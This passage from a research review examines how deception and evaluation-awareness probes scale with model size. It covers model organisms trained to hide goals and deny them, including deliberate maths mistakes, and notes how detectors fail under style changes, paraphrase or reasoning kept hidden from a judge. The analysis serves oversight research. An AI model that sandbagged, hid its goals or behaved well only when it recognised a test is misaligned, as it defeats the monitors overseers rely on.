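In Qwen3.5, recall rises steeply up to 27 billion parameters and then stops rising. The axial probe catches a third fewer of these steps on the largest model than on the second largest. Total size is also a poor guide across families, since the probes did much worse on Nemotron-3 Nano than on two Qwen models with fewer parameters. Nemotron-3 Nano uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, which may matter more than its total size.

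Each model was tested on its own actions, so the test differs between models. Qwen3.5-2B began the side task in only 66 of 206 attempts. On a slightly larger set of scenarios, it completed 5.6% of side tasks, compared with 53% to 75% for larger models in the same family. A probe meant to detect when a model knowingly says something false may fail on such a model because the model has lost track of what it is doing, in which case a better probe would not help.

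The FIBS probes show a similar jump on another kind of lie. Chinese models often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues compared these with truthful answers from the same model. With a follow-up question, AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 on Qwen3.5-2B and at least 0.98 on every larger Qwen3.5 model. The wording of the follow-up question also affected results more on small models. In SHADE-Arena, changing it moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

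As with Ravulapalli and Chadha's Pythia probes, the method seems more likely to require a minimum model size than to improve steadily as models grow. These results give little reason to expect that a method that works at 27 billion parameters will work even better at 397 billion.

### Lie probes as part of training

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, June 2026) uses lie probes to decide which training data needs expensive checking. Developers often train a model on judgements about which of two answers is better, but a cheap judge may prefer a plausible lie. The method therefore trains a linear probe on the model's middle layer and sends any answer the probe flags to a more expensive and more reliable judge. The judgements are used to train a reward model, which scores answers and is then used to train the language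 model. The study covers five Llama-3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion.

The researchers simulated both judges with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie that the probe misses, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie that it flags. With rewards R(truth) and R(lie), the chance that the judgement favours the truth is

P = e^R(truth) / (e^R(truth) + e^R(lie)).

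A missed lie therefore beats the truthful answer 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12% of the time.

After training, the researchers measured undetected deception, the share of the model's answers that are lies the probe misses. With the probe's threshold set for 99% recall, undetected deception fell from 34% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter one. The decline with size was statistically significant in both model families at 80% recall or higher, and noisier below that.

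The fall from 34% to 14% reflects the whole procedure, and the set-up makes it hard to attribute to the probe. Recall was set to the same level at every model size. A truthful answer earns a reward of 1 whether or not the probe flags it, so false positives do not affect the judgements. At 99% recall, the judgements therefore favour the lie about 0.99 × 12% + 0.01 × 73% ≈ 13% of the time at every model size. Model sizes can still differ in which lies the probe misses, how the reward model generalises from them, and how the language model responds.

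If the trained model's lies resembled the lies used to set the threshold, the probe would miss only 1% of them, and undetected deception could not exceed 1% of answers. The smallest model reached 34%, so it must have learned to tell lies that the probe misses. Larger models did this less. Their probes may have missed fewer kinds of lies, or their reward models may have given a smaller bonus to undetected lies. The larger models did not change less overall, because the researchers set the same limit at every size on how far training could move a model from its starting point.

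False positive rates are more direct evidence about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that these rates fell as the models grew when the probe's training data came from the same dataset as the answers it checked. The rates rose sharply when the researchers trained probes on two other datasets, one with 612 simple true and false facts and one in which prompts pressured models to deceive. They then adjusted the threshold until recall was 90%.

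| Model | False positive rate, same dataset | False positive rate, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

The threshold still caught 90% of the lies, so about as much deception went undetected as before. But with the Qwen probes, about half or more of all truthful answers would also go to the expensive judge, which removes most of the saving. Llama did much better than Qwen, but the two models differ in family as well as size, so the comparison does not show that probes work better on unfamiliar data when the model is larger.

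The source of the text also affected the results. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a probe trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the model's own truthful answers when set to catch most lies. Every lie in the dataset contradicts something in the prompt, and the researchers note that a monitor reading the text would detect these lies more reliably than the probe.

### Lies instilled by training

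These comparisons use prompted and ready-written lies, but researchers worry most about lies a model has learned to tell. In their second experiment, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. Some secretly treat the user as a woman, or as a man. Others invent citations in answers about AI safety, or deliberately make mistakes in maths when the question is in English. All mention the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers.

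A denial is a lie only if the model believes it has the behaviour. Fine-tuning could teach a model to give the denial without that belief, and a probe that detected no lie would be correct. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven earlier families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They tested their own model organisms on tasks that require the belief but don't ask about it, such as translating a sentence whose verb form depends on the user's gender. The organisms with a hidden belief about the user's gender used it in 60% of cases on Qwen3.5 and 78% on Qwen3.6. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

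The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies told by the same two base models. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

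The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because of how the researchers filtered the training data. They removed every transcript whose reasoning did not clearly state the hidden belief, so the organisms learned to write down what the judge looks for. A model that also kept its goal out of its reasoning could evade the judge, and this experiment would not reveal that.

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, so the Apollo probe's lower balanced accuracy is largely a matter of its threshold. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold gives a balanced accuracy of

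Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.75 this is about 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe is already close to that, while the Apollo probe could gain a good deal from a better threshold. Even 0.68 is far below its score on prompted lies.

To find out whether fine-tuning caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B with the gender organisms' instructions. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed at about chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its drop. The control covers only one base model and one kind of secret, and testing the other organisms this way might give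 different results.

Some of the overall drop may also come from tuning. The researchers chose each probe's layer and design using prompted lies similar to those in the main test, which gave the probes an advantage there but not on the organisms.

### Better results on the same organisms

In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on the seven of these organisms based on Qwen3.6-27B. They added an eighth, which steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal. A denial was a lie if the goal was the organism's own and honest if it belonged to another organism. They then removed the written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible replies.

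They also tried a baseline that needs no probe, a self-report score. It is the log-probability of the reply that admits a lie minus the log-probability of the reply that denies it.

| Organism | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Axial probe, recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flattery of certain researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
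| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| User is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| User is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Deliberate maths mistakes | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, four of which come from the earlier study. The self-report score did about as well, with a median of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe, and it was clearly better on the two gender organisms. So the trained lies were detectable, but asking the model and measuring how strongly it favoured one reply gave most of the same information as the probe. A model trained to deny having lied might defeat the self-report score but not the probe, though neither study tested this.

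The main results of the two studies use different measures. Cooney and colleagues' 0.65 is a balanced accuracy, at a threshold set on ordinary instructions. The corresponding AUROC is 0.75, which is the number to compare with 0.91. The axial probe's median recall was 40% at a false positive rate of 2%, which gives a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69. This is only a little above 0.65, even though Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on honest answers from the same organism. A strict threshold had a similar effect in *AgentDecept* (2026), where a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%.

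Hollinsworth and colleagues also made a closer comparison, with control questions as the honest examples, no follow-up question and the written reasoning left in.

| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe, AUROC | Axial probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Four with assorted hidden behaviours | about 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Two with a belief about gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Deliberate maths mistakes | about 0.74 | 0.70 |
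| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The larger and broader training set may explain the improvement, but the probe's design may matter as much. Linear probes that read a single layer, trained on the same FIBS data, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer. At the worst layer, the FIBS data therefore gave no advantage over the Did-You-Lie probe. Other differences include the questions, the honest examples and the base models, and the researchers have not separated their effects. Design mattered much less after they added the follow-up question. All four designs then had medians between 0.89 and 0.91.

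The Bird Labs organism provides the best evidence that the probe responds to more than the words of a denial. It promotes the company only when one line of the prompt identifies the user as a business customer. For business customers, the probe separated denials of this goal from honest answers almost perfectly, but for other users, with whom the organism behaves like the original model, AUROC fell to 0.75 and recall to 2%. The denials were similar in both cases, and the prompts differed only in the line identifying the user.

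The maths organism's results are harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has a hidden goal when the conversation contains no maths. When they put a maths question and the organism's answer earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the earlier answer also adds evidence to the transcript, which makes the lie more like those in FIBS. Without the maths question, the self-report score still reached 0.72, and a separate language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.80, so the activations held some information about the lie that the probe did not use.

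Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other auditing methods. A median recall of 40% shows that their results understated how much a probe can detect in the same model organisms, but it doesn't overturn their conclusion. Neither study can settle whether trained lies become easier to detect as models grow, because every organism in both has 27 billion parameters.

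## Whether a trend across model sizes predicts the next size

Lie probes mostly did better on larger models, but the improvement was too irregular to predict the score at the next size up. The boldest claim of a predictable trend concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This ability matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during tests. Two studies used almost the same probing method on different models and reached conflicting results about whether the trend exists.

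### One direction from 203 questions

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They wrote 203 short questions, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B. Each question appears twice, once with the answer that fits a test and once with the answer that fits ordinary use. At every layer, the probe is the difference between the mean activations at the two kinds of answer token, scaled to length 1.

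Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them test questions and half ordinary requests. They scored each prompt by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they computed a direction at each of the 80 layers and kept the one that did best on these same 400 prompts. That direction, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer and 0.584 for prompt length alone.

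The questions look nothing like the 400 prompts, so a low score may only mean that the direction transfers badly. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a large gap of this kind in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The best difference-in-means direction from contrast pairs scored 0.707, while a logistic probe trained on the dataset's own prompts scored 0.996. A trend in the direction's score across model sizes therefore shows how well one direction transfers, which need not match any trend in what the models represent.

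### The claim of a power law

In September 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported results for 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, and that this makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. A power law has the form

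y = aNᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters, so multiplying N by ten always multiplies y by the same factor. Their y is the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5.

AUROC can be at most 0.5 above chance, so a power law can't describe its growth above chance indefinitely. Suppose a probe's AUROC were 0.2 above chance at 1 billion parameters and 0.3 above at 10 billion. The power law would then predict 0.45 above chance at 100 billion, an AUROC of 0.95, and 0.675 above chance at 1 trillion, which is impossible.

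Measuring an AUROC's distance from 0.5 also counts a reversed probe as a success, since 0.2 scores the same as 0.8. This is defensible if the question is only whether the direction separates the two sets of prompts. It is a poor guide to how well the probe would work as a monitor, because an operator would need labelled prompts from the new setting to discover that the scores should be flipped.

The results cover five sizes of Gemma 3 but only two of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), which are too few to test a trend because a line fits any two points. The largest Gemma 3 model also differed from the rest of its family. Its best layer was layer 3, whereas most models peaked somewhat later, in the early-to-middle layers.

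Chaudhary and colleagues' most consequential choice was to leave out Qwen. They did so because earlier reports said Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training, and because Qwen's results did not fit those of the other families. Their appendix shows that awareness did not rise with size in Qwen2.5. Excluding a family partly because it breaks the trend makes the trend across families look more regular than it is.

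### Eleven models with more sizes per family

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) again includes Qwen models. Manek used the same 203 questions and 400 prompts on six sizes of Qwen2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

| Model | Parameters | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
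|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
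| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

Gemma 2 gets steadily worse with size, and Qwen2.5 rises, dips and partly recovers. The highest score belongs to one of the smallest models.

Manek also tested whether Qwen had memorised the prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, Qwen models reproduced the rest no better than the other models did, and all 11 models predicted these prompts less well than comparable ones. This is evidence against simple memorisation, though Qwen's training data could still have included a good deal of text about AI testing in general.

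These results do not refute the original claim for the families it covered. Qwen2.5 is the only family in both studies, and its scores don't rise with size in either. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 are different models from Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1.

The two studies also score layers differently. Manek took the highest AUROC with ordinary use as the positive class, and so would choose a layer at 0.6 over one at 0.2. Chaudhary and colleagues would have chosen the layer at 0.2, which separates the prompts better because it is further from 0.5. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 may therefore separate the prompts better at some layer than its score of 0.586 indicates. Taken literally, Manek's values above 0.5 mean that ordinary requests scored higher along a direction built to point towards tests. Manek accepts that the sign has no clear meaning, since the method builds the direction from answer tokens and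 then applies it to whole prompts.

### Extrapolating from the small Qwen models

Suppose a researcher in 2025 could afford only the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. AUROC rises from 0.711 to 0.792 between them, which is 0.104 for each tenfold increase in size. From 3 to 32 billion is a factor of 10.7, or 1.03 tenfold steps, so a straight line in the logarithm of size predicts

0.792 + 0.104 × 1.03 ≈ 0.90.

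The measured AUROC is 0.730. A power law through the same two points gives a worse prediction, 0.95, because the AUROC's distance from 0.5 grows from 0.211 to 0.292 between those points and would reach 0.45 at the next size.

Some of the miss is noise. For a probe at chance with n prompts in each class, the standard error of AUROC is

√((2n + 1) / (12n²)),

which is 0.029 for n = 200. At an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 it is slightly smaller, about 0.025. Extrapolation magnifies these errors. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the prediction of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.06, and the measured value is about 2.5 standard errors away from it once its own error is included.

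By the same arithmetic, Gemma 2's fall of 0.17 is more than four standard errors and Qwen's drop between 3 and 7 billion parameters is about three, so both deserve attention. The difference of 0.024 between Qwen's two largest models is well within the noise.

Using more model sizes would have improved the forecast. A least-squares line through all five smaller Qwen models predicts 0.746 at 32 billion parameters, close to the measured 0.730. But the line is almost flat, so there is almost no trend to extend, and the prediction is little more than the average of the smaller models.

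### The best of many layers

Each score in both studies comes from the model's highest-scoring layer. Chance tends to inflate the highest of many noisy measurements, so the score overstates how well that layer would do on new prompts.

If every layer's probe were at chance and the errors were independent, the best of 24 layers, the number in the smallest Qwen2.5, would average 0.556, and the best of 64, the number in the 32-billion-parameter model, would average 0.568. Choosing the best layer therefore gives deeper models a slight advantage. Counting reversed probes as successes adds a little more, because chance deviations in either direction then count. Activations in neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. This inflation can't explain a score of 0.79, but the largest Gemma 2's score of 0.586 is not far above what the best of 46 independent layers would reach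 by chance.

Style is a more serious source of inflation than sampling noise. Tests and ordinary requests differ in length and layout, so even a direction unrelated to testing may separate them at some layer. The random direction that scored 0.517 was scored at only one layer. A fairer control would search all the layers again for every random direction, as Gröger and colleagues' correction does for similarity scores. Choosing the layer on half the prompts and scoring it on the other half would remove the inflation from sampling noise.

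### Why the best layer moved

In Qwen2.5, the best layer moves from near the end of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to near the beginning at 14 and 32 billion. Someone who used the 1.5-billion-parameter model's best relative depth on the 32-billion one would probe the wrong end of the network. How much this would lower the score is unknown, because Manek reports only each model's peak score. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 peaked at layer 2.

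Manek suggests that small models pick up local cues that become readable only after much processing, while larger ones encode the nature of the whole prompt early on. Manek's procedure suggests a less interesting explanation for the 14-billion-parameter model's result. The relative depth of 0.021 corresponds to the first of 48 layers, and Manek took activations before that layer's attention step, which combines information from different tokens. At that point, each activation depends only on its own token. The answer tokens differ only in being "A" or "B", so the direction runs from one letter to the other, and scaling it to length 1 magnifies whatever slight imbalance remains between the letters. A prompt's average score is then a weighted count of its words, and an AUROC of 0.754 would reflect differences in wording, not recognition of a test.

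The best layer can also jump when the model stays the same. Nayan and colleagues ran each Qwen3 model with its written reasoning switched on and off, which changes the prompt format but not the weights. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the best layer was layer 33 with reasoning off (AUROC 0.684) and layer 6 with it on (AUROC 0.696). When several layers score almost equally, a small change can move the best layer across most of the network. Part of the shift that Manek attributes to size may have the same cause.

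### The same recipe on other families

Nayan and colleagues used the same kind of direction and a subset of the same dataset, so their results also help show which study's pattern is more typical. The table lists the best AUROCs for their instruction-tuned models, with reasoning turned off for Qwen3.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 0.687, 0.707 |
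| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1, 3, 8 | 0.860, 0.696, 0.718 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5, 1.5, 7 | 0.707, 0.659, 0.675 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 0.718, 0.750, 0.748, 0.727, 0.684 |

Gemma 3 scores rise with model size, which supports Chaudhary and colleagues on the family they covered best. No other family with at least three sizes shows this pattern. The two smallest Llama models score almost exactly as they did in Manek's study, at nearly the same depths. The Gemma 2 results differ from Manek's. Between 2 and 9 billion parameters, Manek's scores fall by 0.096, while the scores here rise by 0.020. The best layer of the 9-billion-parameter model is near the end of the network in one study and layer 4 of 41 in the other. A forecast from the Gemma 2 trend has little value, because two teams using the same method found trends in opposite directions.

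The choice of training questions adds further uncertainty, since changing the prompt wording reversed the size trend in Noël's experiment. Prompt format also matters. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. When a language model rewrote ordinary chat messages as benchmark questions, the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. Training on both formats in both contexts cut this to 7.2%, but that probe was tested on examples from the same four sources as its training data, so it may have learned to recognise the sources.

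### Whether the models use the signal

The two scaling studies did not intervene in any model, so they cannot show that the signal affects behaviour or leads to deception. In Manek's table, the two Qwen models with the best probes scored at or below chance when asked directly. Nayan and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.11) across models between probe scores and the ability to tell test transcripts from real ones. That ability improved by about 0.07 AUROC for each tenfold increase in model size, though instruction tuning often made more difference. Larger models may therefore be somewhat better at recognising tests, even if this probe's scores do not follow a general curve as size increases.

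Steering experiments, which add a probe's direction to the activations while the model runs, give mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once, which lowered its AUROC at recognising test transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552. Steering with a random vector gave 0.685. Reversing the sign made the two vectors lower the AUROC about equally, to 0.601 for the learned vector and 0.608 for the random one.

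Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite the growth of evaluation awareness with model size as a reason to expect the problem to persist. Their probes, built from 16 pairs of prompts, scored above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models they tested, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's score correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the model mentioned being tested, though such mentions were so rare that a strong correlation would have been hard to find. Steering towards the test side of the probe's direction made mentions more common. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest increase was about 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version, so in that family the direction had less influence on the larger model.

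## Whether a change of style defeats probes more easily in larger models

Most tests of probes vary either the model's size or the kind of input, but not both. Kumar varied both in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a May 2026 study of Google's Gemma 3 models. When the writing style changed, probes on the largest model did no better than guessing, while those on a much smaller model did best. This seems to contradict the view that results improve with size, although the comparison depends heavily on which layer each probe reads.

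### Eight styles and four model sizes

Kumar built three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive responses. In the first, the model answers factual questions with a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) to give either honest or false answers. The second contains role-played deception, and the third contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Kumar trained a logistic probe on each layer's activation at the response's last token, then kept the best layer, excluding the first 30% of the network because activations there might mostly reflect the system prompt.

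To test the effect of style, Kumar applied the probe trained on factual questions to new responses. Kumar again prompted for honest or false answers, but now in one of eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic or sarcastic. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses.

| Parameters | Layer | Relative depth | AUROC, plain responses | Mean AUROC, eight styles | Lowest and highest style |
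|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8 of 26 | 31% | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.499, 0.820 |
| 4 billion | 33 of 34 | 97% | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.542, 0.865 |
| 12 billion | 23 of 48 | 48% | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.566, 0.672 |
| 27 billion | 27 of 62 | 44% | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.429, 0.544 |

Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully. Honest and false answers in the training data may differ slightly in style, such as in how much they hedge, and the probe learns these differences. A larger model imitating a pirate would remove more of them than a smaller model would.

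This fits the decline from 4 to 27 billion parameters but not the result for the smallest model. Kumar describes that model as poor at following style instructions, yet its probe did worse than the one on the 4-billion-parameter model. The study also includes no measure of how closely each model followed the styles.

Another reason for doubt is that the probes may have been using something present in the activations but not in the wording of the plain answers, such as a trace of the system prompt. A classifier that used only the words had an AUROC of about 0.55 on the two smaller models and slightly below 0.5 on the two larger ones. It should have done better if honest and false answers differed consistently in vocabulary.

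### Training on more styles, and reading another layer

Kumar then added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic responses to the training data for two of the models and tested the new probes on the other four styles. Mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion one. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the whole decline with size.

Results from the comparison probes in the same experiment, which were trained only on plain responses, don't support that conclusion. The table gives mean AUROC on the four unseen styles.

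| Probe | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training data, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain training data, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Four styles added, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

For the larger model, AUROC rose by 0.498 in total, and 0.436 of that came before any styles were added to the training data. Kumar attributes the difference between the two experiments to a change of layer, from 27 to 34. If that is right, the change of layer accounts for almost nine-tenths of the rise. The two probes trained on plain responses also scored almost the same, so the decline with size had disappeared.

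Adding styled responses to the training data still removed more than three-quarters of the remaining wrongly ordered pairs, with the largest gains on sarcastic and Shakespearean responses. Some of this improvement may come from having more training examples, because Kumar added the styled responses without removing any plain ones.

Each probe's layer was chosen by its AUROC on plain responses, but beyond 30% of the depth this was above 0.996 in all four models, so tiny differences determined the choice. The chosen layers ranged from 31% to 97% of the way through the network, and the model that seemed most robust was the only one with a probe near the end. The ranking of the four sizes could therefore reflect the probe's depth as much as the model's size. To separate these effects, Kumar would need to report scores on styled responses for every layer of every model.

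A change of layer may not be the full explanation either. The probe trained on plain responses also improved on the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.542 to 0.993 on robotic responses, and Kumar does not explain why. Something else may have differed between the experiments and affected both models.

### Typos, word order and paraphrases

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also found the worst results in their largest model. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them, or rearranging them into the word order used by the Star Wars character Yoda. Unlike Kumar, they trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score suggests that the model itself separates true from false less clearly in that form.

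The probes' AUROC fell as the text became more surprising to the model. On simple statements, with a small neural network as the probe, the slope was −0.45 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, −0.43 for the 8-billion one and −1.53 for the 70-billion one. The other families don't show the same pattern. OLMo-2 had slopes of −0.68 at 7 billion parameters and −0.62 at 13 billion, and Gemma 3 had −0.07 at 4 billion and −0.17 at 12 billion.

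The choice of layers is a problem here too. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, as well as the eighth from last and the last. In the 80-layer Llama, this leaves out almost all the layers between 35% and 90% of the depth, where truth probes often work best. The slope may also exaggerate the difference between sizes. If a larger model assigns altered text a higher probability than a smaller one does, the same loss of AUROC produces a steeper slope. When the researchers instead asked the models whether the simple statements were correct, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a gentler slope than the 8-billion one (−0.37 against −0.64).

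Paraphrasing can also defeat probes in small models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an honesty direction with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions and between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased ones. The direction did about equally badly on paraphrased questions in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

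### Deception or the instruction to deceive

A probe can separate Kumar's "deceptive" factual answers from the rest without detecting a lie, because the system prompt alone determines the label. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers contained the correct answer, since the model had failed to lie or had not tried. Kumar kept these answers and, for two models, measured the probe's performance on them separately. In the 4-billion-parameter model, AUROC was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it had not. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 1.000 and 0.998.

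The crude check for lies counted any answer without the expected text as a lie, so it marked "World War II" as a lie when the expected answer was "WWII". But mistakes like this are unlikely to explain such similar scores. Kumar accepts that the probe detects the model's response to a deceptive prompt, which might reflect an intention to deceive or just the presence of the instruction.

The same doubt applies to the probes trained on added styles. Every styled prompt opens with either "Answer honestly." or "Deliberately give a false answer." A probe trained on four styles could therefore score well on the other four by detecting the effect of those sentences rather than deception.

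von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the answer from the prompt. They had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a persona with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Apollo probe, which also learns from instructions to be honest or deceptive, ranked true answers above false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. When the researchers placed both answers after the persona's prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave away the label, AUROC fell to 0.438. They report similar and often worse failures on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the largest model in Kumar's study.

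Another of their tests made truth conflict with obedience to the prompt. The prompt required a number in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below 0.4. The exception scored 0.956, but its scores were reversed on several other tests. The Apollo probe scored 0.170 at layer 22 and 0.520 at layer 4, so its bias towards obedience also depended on the layer.

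von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on data that included both true and false answers to prompts demanding a false one. It scored at least 0.976 on all of these tests in the Llama model. This supports the view that better-balanced training data can fix such failures, though the researchers designed the data with these particular tests in mind. Kumar's styled probes would be easier to interpret if their training data also paired each instruction with both kinds of answer.

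### One direction or many

Kumar also concludes that no single direction represents deception. A probe restricted to the first principal component (the direction along which activations vary most) scored between 0.609 and 0.804 on the factual questions, while probes using five components scored between 0.908 and 0.990.

But an ordinary linear probe also uses only one direction, and it scored at least 0.998. Combining five components v₁ to v₅ doesn't change this, because the resulting weights

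w = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅v₅

still form a single vector. The result shows only that the useful direction is not the one with the most variation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one that ranges from −10 to 10 for reasons unrelated to deception and one that is 1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones. The first component follows the first number and has an AUROC of 0.5, although the second number separates the answers perfectly. Yoo and Skapars found a similar mismatch in real activations. In their two harder transfer tests, the components with the most variance did much worse than an equal number chosen for how well they transferred.

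A second test, which looked for a shared deception subspace, has a more basic flaw. For each pair of responses, Kumar subtracted the honest activation from the deceptive one to get a difference vector dᵢ. With m as the mean of these vectors, their variance along a direction v of length 1 is

average of (v · dᵢ)² − (v · m)².

Kumar compared the largest variances with those obtained after randomly reversing the signs of the difference vectors, and found no component that exceeded the randomised level in any of the eight comparisons listed. If each reversal applies to a whole vector, this result is almost guaranteed. Reversing signs leaves every (v · dᵢ)² unchanged but brings the mean close to zero, so the randomised data have at least as much variance in every direction, apart from small chance differences. A strong shared deception direction would make the mean larger and the real variance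 smaller, so the test would be even less likely to detect it.

Kumar's test of whether the probes detect uncertainty instead of deception is more convincing. Across the four models and three datasets, the correlation between probe score and the spread of the model's next-token predictions was never stronger than 0.454. Removing the part of the activations that correlated with this spread lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

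### What an AUROC of 0.147 means

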